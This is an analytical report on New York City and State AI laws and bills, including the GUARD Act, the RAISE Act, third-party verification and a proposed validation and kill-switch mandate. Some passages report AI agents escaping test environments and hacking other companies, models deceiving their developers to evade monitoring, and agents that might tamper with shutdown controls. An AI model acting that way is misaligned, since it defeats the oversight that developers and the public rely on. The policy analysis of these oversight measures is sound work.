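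The cost was tiny next to the budget gap. The more serious problem was that a business owner could have broken the law by following the city's own advice. Local Law 35 offered little protection, since agencies do not have to report whether a tool's output is correct. It was also unclear who could order an agency to switch off a bad tool. When Gutiérrez asked at the hearing whether OTI might recommend that an agency stop using one, Foard replied that it was too early to know what the process would be. In this case, the decision to switch off the tool eventually came from a new mayor, who had political reasons to criticize the old one.

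### What the GUARD Act requires

On November 25, 2025, the Council passed three bills together called the Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure (GUARD) Act. Intro 199 passed 48 to 0. All three bills appear in *Local Laws of 2025* (2025) on intro.nyc, a site that tracks Council legislation, although Mayor Adams had been vetoing other bills at the time. The three laws assign nearly all their duties to a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability.

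| Bill | Enacted as | What the office must do | The original bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intro 199 | Local Law 188 | Analyze agencies' tools, assess the risks of new ones before deployment, take complaints and comments from the public, carry out corrective action, and report a summary of its assessments to the mayor and the Council | An office that could investigate complaints and make recommendations, with no stated power to correct anything |
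| Intro 926 | Local Law 193 | Set basic standards for agencies that develop, buy, deploy or use AI affecting the public | OTI would have written rules on responsible use |
| Intro 1024 | Local Law 195 | Publish a list of the AI systems it has assessed before deployment | The mayor or a chosen agency would have published a list of approved tools, updated every six months |

The descriptions of the enacted bills come from the New York City Council's announcement of the vote and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024), not from the text of the laws. The original versions are in the New York City Council's *Int. No. 199*, OTI's testimony and intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 1024* (2024).

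Local Law 188 set a June 2026 deadline for creating the office. The New York City Council's announcement gives no date for the first standards or the first public list. According to the Council, the standards should cover fairness testing, privacy, transparency and independent evaluation, and the office should take over the yearly reporting under Local Law 35.

If an agency ignores the standards or uses a harmful tool, the office can take "corrective action". The summaries do not define this phrase, which could mean anything from asking an agency to retrain a model to ordering it to stop using one. They also do not mention fines. Fining an agency would mostly move money from one city account to another, so the power to suspend a tool or block its purchase would matter more.

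The Council calls the office independent, but the original bill put it under the city's technology commissioner, with a director appointed by the mayor. If the final law kept that arrangement, the office would have to assess the tools of its own parent agency, OTI, which reported eight for 2025.

The wording of Intro 1024 changed from a list of "approved" tools to a list of "assessed" ones. Approval would have meant that somebody had judged a tool acceptable, but a tool can be listed as assessed even if the assessment went badly, so New Yorkers will also need the findings. Because the list covers assessments made before deployment, it may also leave out tools that agencies already use, including the ACS model.

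### The dispute over fixed rules and enforcement

OTI had opposed much of this at the October 2024 hearing. In citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 926* (2024), Foard argued that formal rules might be unnecessary because the Adams administration's AI Action Plan already provided for a governance structure. He also warned that rules could quickly go out of date and make it harder for OTI to revise its guidance.

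Menin, who sponsored Intro 926, told Foard she found this "shocking", according to the transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *Council Member Julie Menin questions OTI on AI governance and responsible use*. "Rulemaking does not need to be rigid", she said, and the city could build in flexibility for changing technology. She asked how the Council could trust the existing system when the Department of Education had used an AI tool, Teach to One 360, without reporting it under the executive order that came before Local Law 35. Foard answered that he shared her goals, that Local Law 35 now required much of that reporting, and that OTI needed as much flexibility as possible to keep pace with the technology.

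The city's experience regulating hiring software partly supports OTI's position. DCWP finished its rules 17 months after the Council voted for bias audits, and ChatGPT came out in the meantime. A rule that named particular models or tests could be obsolete before it took effect. But most of what Menin wanted was procedural, and duties to test for bias, protect private data and get an outside evaluation make as much sense for a chatbot as for a 2018 risk model.

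The alternative from the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) was also slow, and nobody had to follow it. By the October 2024 hearing, OTI had started or completed 31 of the 37 goals in the Action Plan, published in October 2023. A year later, it was still promising new or updated policy documents "imminently" in its *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025). When Gutiérrez asked at the 2024 hearing what would happen to an agency that disregarded OTI's AI principles, Foard could not name a specific enforcement mechanism.

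OTI had more practical objections to the new office. Foard said in citymeetings.nyc's *Feedback on Introduction 199* (2024) that the office might unintentionally dismantle the process OTI was building to assess AI risks, along with its staffing for Local Law 35. He added that the office would take on some of the work of the city's Commission on Human Rights, which investigates discrimination. The overlap is a real concern, since a person who suspects that a city algorithm discriminated against them could complain to either body. The two could handle this by agreeing on who takes which cases.

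Darío Maestro, a lawyer at the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (STOP), a New York privacy group, supported the bills but thought them too weak. In citymeetings.nyc's *Testimony by Darío Maestro*, he asked the Council to let the office investigate agencies, penalize them and enforce corrections when a tool proves harmful or an agency does not comply. He also wanted the office to have the power to subpoena a tool's code and test it for bias. He said agencies should stop using AI in sensitive areas such as housing, employment, law enforcement and social services until the city had standards.

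The Council met some of these demands. It added corrective action to Intro 199, but the published summaries mention no penalties, subpoena power or moratorium. Subpoena power could matter a great deal for tools that agencies buy, because a vendor may refuse to let the city examine its code. The city could also require access to the code in its contracts, much as one of the 2026 bills would use contracts to get reports of safety incidents.

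Maestro's proposed moratorium is harder to defend. It would have stopped a chatbot that gives tenants wrong advice, but it might also have stopped ACS from using its model to choose cases for extra review. Reviewers would then have had to pick 3,000 of 50,000 cases by some other method, which could have been worse. A moratorium only on new tools would have let ACS keep using its model, but it would also have left harmful tools in use.

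### The office so far

The city missed the June deadline. OTI had told the Council in March 2026 that the office would exist by then, and the new budget included $1.4 million for six employees. In July, McDonough found no sign that the office existed, and neither City Hall nor OTI would give details of their progress. It is unclear whether the office opened later in the year. The standards and the public list both depend on the office, so the three laws could have little practical effect without it.

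Gutiérrez had seen that setting up the office could be delayed, so after the November vote her staff began drafting a memo to help the incoming administration do it. In July she was still optimistic, partly because of her conversations with Rashida Richardson, a civil-rights lawyer who advises the administration on technology, and Lisa Gelobter, the city's chief technology officer.

City agencies are expanding their use of AI. The Department of Transportation is extending a pilot program that analyzes street traffic with AI-powered sensors, and Mamdani has announced a plan to hire technologists to build tools inside the government, so that the city depends less on vendors. Software the city builds itself should be easier to inspect, but someone will still have to assess it.

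Six employees could find this difficult. The Local Law 35 list grew by 31 tools in 2025. At that pace, each employee would have to assess about five new tools a year, as well as write standards, answer complaints and analyze the 86 tools already listed. John Paul Farmer, a chief technology officer under de Blasio, told City & State that he would watch whether reviews were fast enough for agencies and left room to experiment with low-risk uses, according to Route Fifty. A sensible office would probably spend most of its time on tools like the ACS model and do only a short check before letting an agency test a program that drafts social media posts.

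### Bills to extend the approach

Julie Won's Intro 919, from May 2026, would create another AI office, this one within DCWP and also covering private companies. Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), an AI-assisted news article, describes an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight under a director chosen by the DCWP commissioner. The office would take complaints through an online portal about unlawful uses of AI in decisions on jobs, housing, credit and city services. It would also run public outreach and issue consumer advisories. It could recommend enforcement or refer cases to other agencies, but could not impose penalties itself. The bill had seven sponsors in late May and was before the Committee on Consumer and Worker Protection.

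A single portal would help people who now have to find the right agency through 311. It would do less for tenants or borrowers who do not know that an algorithm was involved. DCWP's complaint system for hiring tools has the same weakness. The office would also rely on other laws to define which uses of AI are unlawful. It might be more useful if it could look for violations without waiting for a complaint.

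A narrower bill, from Council Member Eric Dinowitz, deals with the public schools. intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 959* (2026) dates it to June 30 and lists it as in the Committee on Education. It would require the schools chancellor to publish the Department of Education's procedure for approving algorithmic tools, and then a yearly report on the approved ones. For each tool the report would include:

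- its purpose, and any limits on its use, including whether students may use it
- whether anyone has assessed it for bias, accuracy and compliance with privacy laws
- its total cost and how widely schools have adopted it

The report would also include data on student use and on the funding that schools received for the tools. Local Law 35 does not require any of the information on costs, adoption or assessments. The schools reported seven tools under that law for 2025.

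The bill came during a larger debate about whether AI belongs in classrooms at all. Parent groups, teachers and a bipartisan majority of the Council had asked for a moratorium on AI tools in schools, McDonough reports, but Mamdani and his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, did not agree to a full one. By mid-September the city had new policies on AI and screen time, which Public Advocate Jumaane Williams called a "first step, not a final word" in *NYC Public Advocate Argues for A.I. Guardrails and Screen Time Limits* (2026). Dinowitz's bill would help parents find out which tools the department has approved, but it would not ban any. The report would not include chatbots that teachers use without approval.

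## New York State's law on frontier AI developers

New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act places duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models, unlike Local Law 144, which regulates employers, and the GUARD Act, which regulates city agencies. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Hochul signed it on December 19, after its sponsors had agreed to a substantial rewrite. She signed the rewritten version on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Most of the City Council's bills deal with companies or harms that the state law does not cover, although the Chamber of Commerce has suggested that the law may make them unnecessary.

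### Which companies and risks the law covers

The amended text of the law, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Ten thousand chips, each performing a million billion operations a second, would take about 116 days to reach that total. The law applies to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York State, but exempts academic research at the state's universities.

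Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a "frontier developer". If the company and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has many more duties. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that companies that only use other developers' models or build products on them have no duties under the law. The law therefore applies to Anthropic but not to a shop that runs a customer-service chatbot on Claude.

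The law is mainly about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act such as theft or murder, without meaningful human oversight
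- evaded the control of its developer or user

Biased hiring software and bad legal advice from a chatbot therefore fall outside the law, however many people they affect.

### What developers must publish

A large developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes in detail how it handles catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover, among other things:

- the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has dangerous capabilities
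- the safeguards it applies to such a model, and how it reviews them before release
- its use of outside parties to assess risks and safeguards
- how it protects unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft
- how it identifies and responds to safety incidents

The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons.

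The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but the developer chooses what the framework promises. A developer that commits to four weeks of testing before each release risks a fine if it stops after three, while one that commits to "appropriate testing" runs much less risk. The requirement to describe measures "in detail" limits such vagueness somewhat, but how much will depend on how strictly the state interprets it.

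Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. Smaller developers need only include basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved, though the law apparently does not require them to use any. They must also send the state a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Without those summaries, the state might learn little about a powerful model before its public release.

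### When developers must report an incident

The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) gives every frontier developer 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public-records law, but from 2028 the state will publish anonymized, aggregated information about them in a yearly report to the governor and legislative leaders.

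The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It also covers unauthorized access to a model's weights, or loss of control over the model, but only if somebody dies or is injured. The only other incident a developer has to report is a model using deception to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

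The law would not require a report if a foreign government stole a model's weights and nobody was hurt. It probably would not require one for many of the break-ins that alarmed the Council in 2026 either, unless the AI agent also deceived its developer or the damage was enormous. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, describes agents that escaped supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies.

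The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have required developers to report the theft or escape of model weights, and any model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the incident gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That would probably have covered both the theft and many of the break-ins.

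### Who enforces the law

The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) office, a new part of the state's Department of Financial Services, will oversee registration and incident reporting and can write further rules. In September 2026, it made its first full-time hire, deputy director Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at an AI security company. Large developers each pay a share of the office's costs, so DIGIT's budget should be more secure than that of the city's Office of Algorithmic Accountability.

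A large developer must register to operate a frontier model in the state. It must name its offices, contacts and major owners, and renew the filing every two years. DIGIT opened its registration portal on November 10, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A week later Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit to pursue violations, though it was still hiring.

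The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. DIGIT can also fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to register. The law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident, even though smaller developers have the same 72-hour deadline as large ones. Individuals cannot sue under the law.

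### What lawmakers removed

The RAISE Act lost its provisions in two stages, first in the legislature and then in negotiations with the governor.

| Provision | Earlier 2025 version | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No |
| Protection for employees who report danger | Yes | No | No |
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
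| Test for the main duties | More than $100 million spent on computing to train frontier models | The same | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a major harm | 100 or more | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | $10 million and $30 million | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million |

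The earlier version, which the New York State Senate printed as S. 6953-A, would have required large developers to hire an outside auditor every year and give it unredacted documents. The auditor would have checked compliance with all the bill's safety requirements, including the ban on unreasonably risky releases, and assessed the developer's internal controls. The developer would have had to publish the audit report with appropriate redactions.

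The employee section would have barred developers from silencing or punishing workers who told the company or the attorney general about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company was obeying the law. It covered contractors, unpaid advisers and corporate officers as well as ordinary employees. A worker who suffered retaliation could have received up to $10,000 from the developer's fine.

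Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) reported on the protections on May 12, 2025. By the time the bill passed a month later, the legislature had removed both the protections and the audit, without explaining either cut in the bill. Hochul's bargaining cannot be the reason, because it came after the cuts. The sponsors may have wanted a shorter bill that was easier to pass, but that is a guess. The cuts did not win over NetChoice, a trade association. Five days after the vote, Hedger (2025), in *Veto request for New York Senate Bill S6953B*, asked Hochul on its behalf to reject the bill, arguing that it would add to a patchwork of state rules and put liability on developers that belonged elsewhere.

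The later cuts came from negotiations that Hochul opened by proposing to replace the whole bill with nearly the exact wording of California's law, SB 53, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, kept the 72-hour deadline, where California allows 15 days, and secured the new oversight office. They lost the ban on unsafe releases and the coverage test based on computing costs.

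*Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's explanation that the original bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". This is a fair criticism of the release ban, because the bill did not define an "unreasonable" risk and a developer might not have learned that it had misjudged one until the attorney general sued. It is a poor explanation for the smaller fines, since a $30 million maximum is as specific as a $3 million one.

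The revenue test is clear, but it misses some companies lawmakers had meant to cover. A start-up can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model while earning little revenue. It would have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report, but would not need a safety framework. Route Fifty notes that the original test would also have covered AI companies in countries such as China, which generally have less revenue.

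### The 2026 bill on third-party verification

On May 15, 2026, Gounardes introduced a bill to restore a yearly outside check on large developers. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026) would make each one hire a "third party verifier" to answer four questions:

- Did the developer follow its own framework, and where did it fall short?
- Which parts of the framework are too vague for anyone to assess compliance properly?
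- Were the redactions in its published documents justified?
- Do its statements to the public and the government about catastrophic risk conflict with what the verifier found?

The verifier would get unredacted documents, everything the developer had filed with DIGIT and any other material reasonably necessary for the work. But it would not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. If a company promised to delay any model that scored above a set threshold on a bioweapons test, the verifier would check whether the company ran the test and kept its promise. The company could still get a clean report if it had set the threshold too high to catch a dangerous model.

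Under the 2025 audit, the auditor would also have considered whether the company had released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares future AI auditors to financial accounting firms. The comparison works for access to records and checks on compliance, but accountants measure companies against common accounting standards, while under S. 10373 each developer would largely write its own standards.

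The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, as employers do under Local Law 144. To address the conflict of interest, the bill would prohibit payment that depends on the findings and bar either side from having a financial stake in the other. From January 1, 2029, developers could use only verifiers accredited by DIGIT, which would assess their technical expertise, experience with corporate compliance and handling of conflicts. DIGIT would have to adopt the accreditation rules by July 1, 2028, and could bar a verifier's staff from taking jobs at frontier developers for some time afterward.

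These rules are stronger than the city's rules for bias audits, under which DCWP does not approve auditors, but they still allow a developer to replace a strict verifier with a more lenient one the following year. DIGIT could address this in its regulations, for example by requiring a minimum contract length.

The publication rules also avoid a problem with Local Law 144, under which employers could pay for a bias audit and then decline to post it. Here the verifier itself would publish a summary within 60 days of finishing its report, and the developer would have to link to the summary within another 15 days. The full report would be exempt from public-records requests. DIGIT and the attorney general could read an unredacted copy only if they asked for it. A developer that broke these rules would face the same $1 million and $3 million maximum fines as for other violations.

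Assembly Member Jordan Wright requested a matching bill, *A. 11636* (2026), which went to the Committee on Science and Technology on July 29. A bill tracker, Smith Moses (2026), showed both bills in committee and no co-sponsors in the Senate, and there has been no reported movement since. The legislature's two-year session ends at the close of 2026, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce the proposal in January. Governor Hochul may be receptive. *AI regulation will be a key topic in State of the State* (Wilson, 2026) reported in late November that she planned to feature AI regulation in her annual address, though that doesn't mean she will support audits.

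### The state law beside the city's bills

The table sets the state law against the relevant bills before the Council.

| | State: RAISE Act | City: proposed bills |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of frontier models, with most duties only for those above $500 million in revenue | Companies that market, sell or deploy AI systems in the city, apparently without a size limit; city contractors for incident reports |
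| Disclosure | Safety framework, transparency report for each new model, registration | Information about AI tools; exact contents not reported |
| Audit | None; S. 10373 would add a yearly check that developers follow their frameworks | Third-party validation before a system goes on the market or into use |
| Incident deadline | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
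| Whistleblowers | No protection or payment in the act | Protection for good-faith reports of public safety concerns; a share of fines |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation; $1,000 a day for failing to register | Civil and possibly criminal penalties, amounts not reported; residents could sue over some harms |

In the testimony he wrote for the Chamber, Tomkowitz says only that the Council should "assess whether the bills before it are necessary" now that the state has enacted the RAISE Act. He does not show which bills duplicate duties the state law already imposes. He also supports some of the package in principle, including protection for whistleblowers, so he can hardly mean that the state law makes all of it unnecessary.

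Only two of the ten bills clearly overlap with the RAISE Act, and the overlap is partial. The disclosure bill could make frontier developers publish some of the same information twice. The incident bill could make a developer with a city contract report the same event to both governments. Most other companies would not have to repeat anything, because the state law does not apply to them.

The remaining bills would go beyond the RAISE Act, which has no validation requirement, kill switch, bounties or right to sue, and doesn't regulate deepfakes or how chatbots treat their users. The act also doesn't require city agencies to plan for emergencies or report on their workforce. The city's whistleblower bill would restore, for at least some workers, the kind of protection the legislature removed in 2025. James's office has publicized a portal where tech workers can report dangerous AI development,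 as Spangler notes, but the portal doesn't protect their jobs.

The Chamber's argument would be stronger if the state did more. S. 10373 would overlap with the city's validation bill, although its yearly check on whether a company keeps its promises is quite different from a test that a product must pass before sale. Hochul also said in September that the state could look into a kill switch. If the state required one, a separate city version might add little except another set of specifications.

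Tomkowitz's warning about conflicting rules is stronger. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), and New York deliberately took much of its wording from California. A city law with its own definitions would undo some of that consistency. The RAISE Act makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws, which shows that the legislature did not mean them to be a developer's only obligations but does not settle whether the city has the power to add to them.

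The argument also depends on the state law surviving. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws, and DWT considers the RAISE Act a possible "prime target". The city's bills would be a poor backup, however, because a federal law or court ruling that displaced the state's rules would probably threaten similar city rules.

For incident reports, the Council could follow the state's approach. The RAISE Act allows DIGIT to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule, as long as the developer sends the state a copy of each report. The city could likewise accept a copy of a state report if it arrived within 24 hours. The city would still need its own rule for events that the state does not count, such as a break-in at a city agency in which nobody is hurt. It also cannot rely on DIGIT to pass on reports, because the office is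 allowed, but not required, to share them with other governments.

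## The bill requiring outside validation and a kill switch

Intro 2602 would impose a stricter condition on AI companies than either the RAISE Act or Local Law 144. A company could not market, offer for sale, sell or deploy an AI model in the city until an outside validator had assessed it, and every system would also need a kill switch.

Much of the published detail about the bill comes from critics. AlleyWatch's *Should AI Be Regulated City by City?* (2026), an opinion column, describes the main clauses and argues against them, and Tomkowitz discusses some of the same clauses in his testimony for the Chamber of Commerce. Chen confirms the ban and the kill switch in a news report. All three summarize the bill, so its full text may resolve some of the questions they raise.

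### What counts as an AI model

Both critics think the bill defines AI much too broadly. Tomkowitz says the package's definitions could capture ordinary products such as customer service technologies and productivity applications. New York's other laws use a second test to narrow their scope: the RAISE Act has its computing threshold, and Local Law 144 counts only tools that weigh heavily in a hiring decision. If Intro 2602 has no such test, an email program that suggests the end of a sentence would need the same validation as a model that can break into computer networks.

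A broad definition with a list of exceptions would be harder to evade, though. DCWP's narrow reading of "substantially assist" has let employers decide for themselves that Local Law 144 does not apply to them. A threshold based on computing power will also probably miss a growing number of dangerous models each year, because small models keep getting better.

The bill's effect also depends on whether it regulates models or systems. A model is the trained program that turns an input into an output. A system adds instructions, filters, stored data and often the ability to use other software, and one model can run inside thousands of systems. AlleyWatch describes a ban on unvalidated models, while Chen and Tomkowitz write about systems. If the bill requires validation of models, one validation could cover every product built on a model but would reveal little about how any of those products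 behaves. Validators would test what New Yorkers use if each system had to be validated, but they would need to run thousands of tests.

The ban covers marketing and deployment as well as sales. A company might therefore break the law by advertising a product on the subway while a validator was still testing it. Deployment includes free chatbots and perhaps software that a company uses only internally, which could matter to the large developers. AlleyWatch puts Google's New York workforce at roughly 14,000, and some of those people presumably work with unreleased models. Checking a dangerous model before internal use might be sensible, since some of the agents in the summer's incidents escaped from test environments. But developers have to run a model to find and fix its faults, so without an exception for testing, nobody in the city could get a model ready for validation.

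### What the validator would assess

According to AlleyWatch, the validator would look at data quality, bias, decision outputs, privacy, security and anything else NYC Cyber Command requires. Most of these checks suit software that makes decisions about people. For a program that recommends which tenants a landlord should accept, a validator could check whether the training records were accurate, compare acceptance rates between groups as a bias audit does, and use past records to estimate how often the program would have turned away tenants who went on to pay their rent.

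The same exercise is harder with a chatbot, which writes about any subject and does not select anybody. A validator could send it pairs of questions that differ only in the asker's name and compare the answers, but would still have to decide which subjects to ask about.

The list omits loss of control, the danger Coxon described to the Council, and help with building weapons, which is central to the RAISE Act's definition of catastrophic risk. A validator could cover some of this under "security" if the term includes protecting people from the model as well as protecting the model from attack. Otherwise, covering these risks would depend on Cyber Command, whose main job has been defending the city's computer systems.

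Cyber Command's power to add requirements would let the city respond to new dangers without passing another law. But companies would not know what the bill requires until the agency finished writing the requirements. That could take a long time, as it did for the much simpler rules on bias audits.

Reports on the bill don't mention a pass mark either. If a validator only has to complete an assessment, a company could sell a badly biased product and truthfully call it validated. If the model has to pass, somebody must decide how much bias or how many wrong answers the city will tolerate. Unless Cyber Command set those limits, each validator would set its own, and companies would look for the most lenient one.

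### What a kill switch can do

Chen describes the kill switch as human-operated, so an automatic cutoff alone would not be enough. What a switch can do depends on where the model runs. A company that hosts a chatbot on its own servers can stop answering requests. An agent is harder to stop because it may have started other programs, saved passwords or copied files to other machines. A useful switch has to end the agent's own process, cancel its passwords and find whatever it left running elsewhere. The switch cannot recall an email or undo a payment. It also has to be somewhere the agent cannot reach, because an agent that can escape a test environment might be able to tamper with the software that controls it.

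Shutting a model down can do harm too. A hospital that uses a model to sort patients' messages could lose that service because of a fault in an unrelated product built on the same model. Developers could reduce this risk with separate controls to shut off one agent, one customer's access or the whole model. AlleyWatch notes that a city technology office, rather than an established standard, may define what counts as a compliant switch, so the city might have to work out such details itself.

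The accounts of Intro 2602 also don't specify who could order a company to use the switch. By contrast, a federal bill introduced on July 23, 2026, would require developers to keep the technical capacity to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do it, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* (2026). Edwards's *Governor Hochul Now Thinks NY May Need a 'Kill Switch' for AI* (2026) reports that Governor Hochul's interest in a state kill switch follows California's lead.

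A national shutdown order makes more sense than a city one for a model that runs everywhere. If the city alone ordered a shutdown, a company might cut off only its New York users, and that would not stop an AI agent running in Ohio from breaking into the city's computers.

### The $25,000 penalty

The business would owe $25,000 for each instance, and the validator would face the same penalty. According to AlleyWatch, Menin has said the city would count every agent in a swarm, a group of agents working together, as a separate instance. A company that deployed 40 unvalidated agents would owe $1 million, which equals the RAISE Act's maximum fine for a first violation. A validator that had wrongly approved the agents might owe another $1 million.

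Much depends on what counts as an instance. Suppose a company runs one unvalidated model for eight customers in the city, each customer uses five agents, and the company starts the agents afresh every day for 30 days.

| What counts as an instance | Number of instances | Penalty for the company |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each customer | 8 | $200,000 |
| Each agent | 40 | $1 million |
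| Each agent, each day | 1,200 | $30 million |

Menin's reading makes the penalty grow with the size of the deployment, which is useful because $25,000 would be trivial for a company worth billions. But the number of agents is a poor measure of danger. Software can copy an agent in seconds, and a company could cut its exposure to $25,000 by giving one powerful agent the work of 40, while a firm that used 40 simple agents to sort invoices would owe $1 million.

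The Council could avoid this by tying the penalty to the company's revenue or to the number of people affected. If it prefers to count agents, it should put that in the bill, because a court would start from the text rather than the Speaker's explanation of it.

### Following three products through the bill

A frontier chatbot is the easiest case. The developer trains the model, runs it and sells it under its own name, so it is clear who needs the validation and who controls the kill switch. But developers keep changing the model, the hidden instructions it follows and the filters around it. Suppose a developer makes a change every two weeks, and each change needs a new validation that takes six weeks. The developer will have made three more changes by the time the validator approves the first, and New Yorkers will always be using an old version.

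Requiring a new validation for every update could make AI models less safe. A developer might fix a jailbreak the day it is discovered, but would have to leave the flawed version on the market until the fix was validated. If updates never require a new validation, however, a company could get approval for a modest model and then replace it with a far more capable one under the same name. The RAISE Act requires a new transparency report when a developer substantially modifies a model, and the Council could start from that test. It could also let companies release security fixes immediately and have the validator review them afterward.

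A 14-person firm might pay a large developer for access to a model, add its own screens and instructions, and sell the result as a tool for scheduling shop staff. A shoe store in Queens might then use the tool to assign shifts. The developer, the firm and the store could each be the one that "deploys" the model. AlleyWatch raises the same question about accounting firms, clinics and retailers, and points out that most such businesses cannot inspect the underlying model. If the developer, the firm and the store all count, one unvalidated tool could bring three penalties totaling $75,000, including $25,000 for the store.

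A sensible rule would let the scheduling firm rely on the developer's validation for the training data and the model's security, but hold the firm responsible for what it added. The underlying model could do well on a bias test while the scheduling tool gives the worst shifts to parents because of instructions the firm wrote. Updates would still be a problem, since the developer could change the model overnight and the firm might only find out afterward. The shutdown control is simpler because the firm can cut its connection to the model and the store can go back to a spreadsheet.

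The bill is hardest to apply to freely downloadable models. The developer, perhaps a university group or a foreign company, publishes the weights, and anyone can copy them without buying anything. If the developer has no staff, customers or advertising in New York, the city would have trouble showing that the developer deployed the model there. Whether the city may regulate sales across state lines is a separate question.

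A person who runs a model on a computer in Brooklyn is easier to find than its developer, but accounts differ on whether the bill covers that person. Chen writes that the bill would restrict businesses, while AlleyWatch writes that it prohibits anyone from deploying an unvalidated model. If AlleyWatch is right, a student experimenting at home could be liable.

When people download a model and run it on their own computers, its developer has no connection to the copies and cannot switch them off. The developer could build a remote shutdown into the software it publishes, but users could remove that feature. Users can always turn off their own computers. If that satisfies the bill, the kill switch requirement changes nothing for these models. If it doesn't, the city would in effect be banning them, including small ones that researchers and start-ups use because they are cheap and keep data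 private. People who wanted to use a model for crime would presumably ignore the ban.

Downloadable models are in one respect better suited to validation than hosted chatbots, because the file doesn't change by itself. Anyone can compute the file's hash, a short digital fingerprint, and confirm that it matches the version the validator tested. One validation could then cover every unmodified copy in the city. But users can also retrain the model and remove its safeguards, and the altered version would need its own validation.

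### The case for mandatory audits

A company knows far more about its model than outsiders do, and it earns more if the model looks safe, so its own test results are hard to trust even when they are true. According to EPIC's account of the October hearing, the whistleblowers said companies did not test carefully enough for risks before deployment. People who resign in protest are not a random sample of employees, so this does not show how common poor testing is. But the case for outside validation doesn't depend on every company being careless, because a company that tests a model for three months has no easy way to prove it to a customer who is comparing it with a rival that tested for a week.

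Customers can't judge for themselves whether an AI product is safe. A business might use an AI agent for a year before an unusual request makes it leak customer records. Buyers who can't tell which products were properly tested won't pay extra for testing. If testing adds $10 to the price of a $100 product, the company that does it has to charge $110 for something that looks identical to its rival's, and it will be tempted to stop testing. A trusted outside check would let it charge $110 and keep its customers. This gives some economic support to Menin's view, as she told Gioino, that regulation improves people's faith in AI products.

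The argument so far supports only voluntary certification, in which companies choose to pay for a seal of approval. The case for a mandate rests on harm to people who never bought the product. An AI agent can break into the systems of an organization that has never used it, and that organization's losses don't factor into the deal between the agent's developer and its customers. Even perfectly informed buyers would therefore ask for too little testing. The companies with the most to hide would also be the least likely to seek certification.

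Making companies liable for the harm their models cause would also give them a reason to test the models, without the city having to prescribe how. Liability works less well for a disaster that would cost more than the company and its insurers could pay, and it depends on victims being able to trace the harm to a model. An audit can find a fault before anyone is hurt, but only if the auditor looks in the right place, so using both is better than relying on either alone.

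### The case against, with replies

One difficulty is that there is no agreed definition of a safe model. Elevator inspectors work from a code, but no comparable standard sets how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice or how to measure it. Tomkowitz wants clear, objective and public standards before any enforcement begins.

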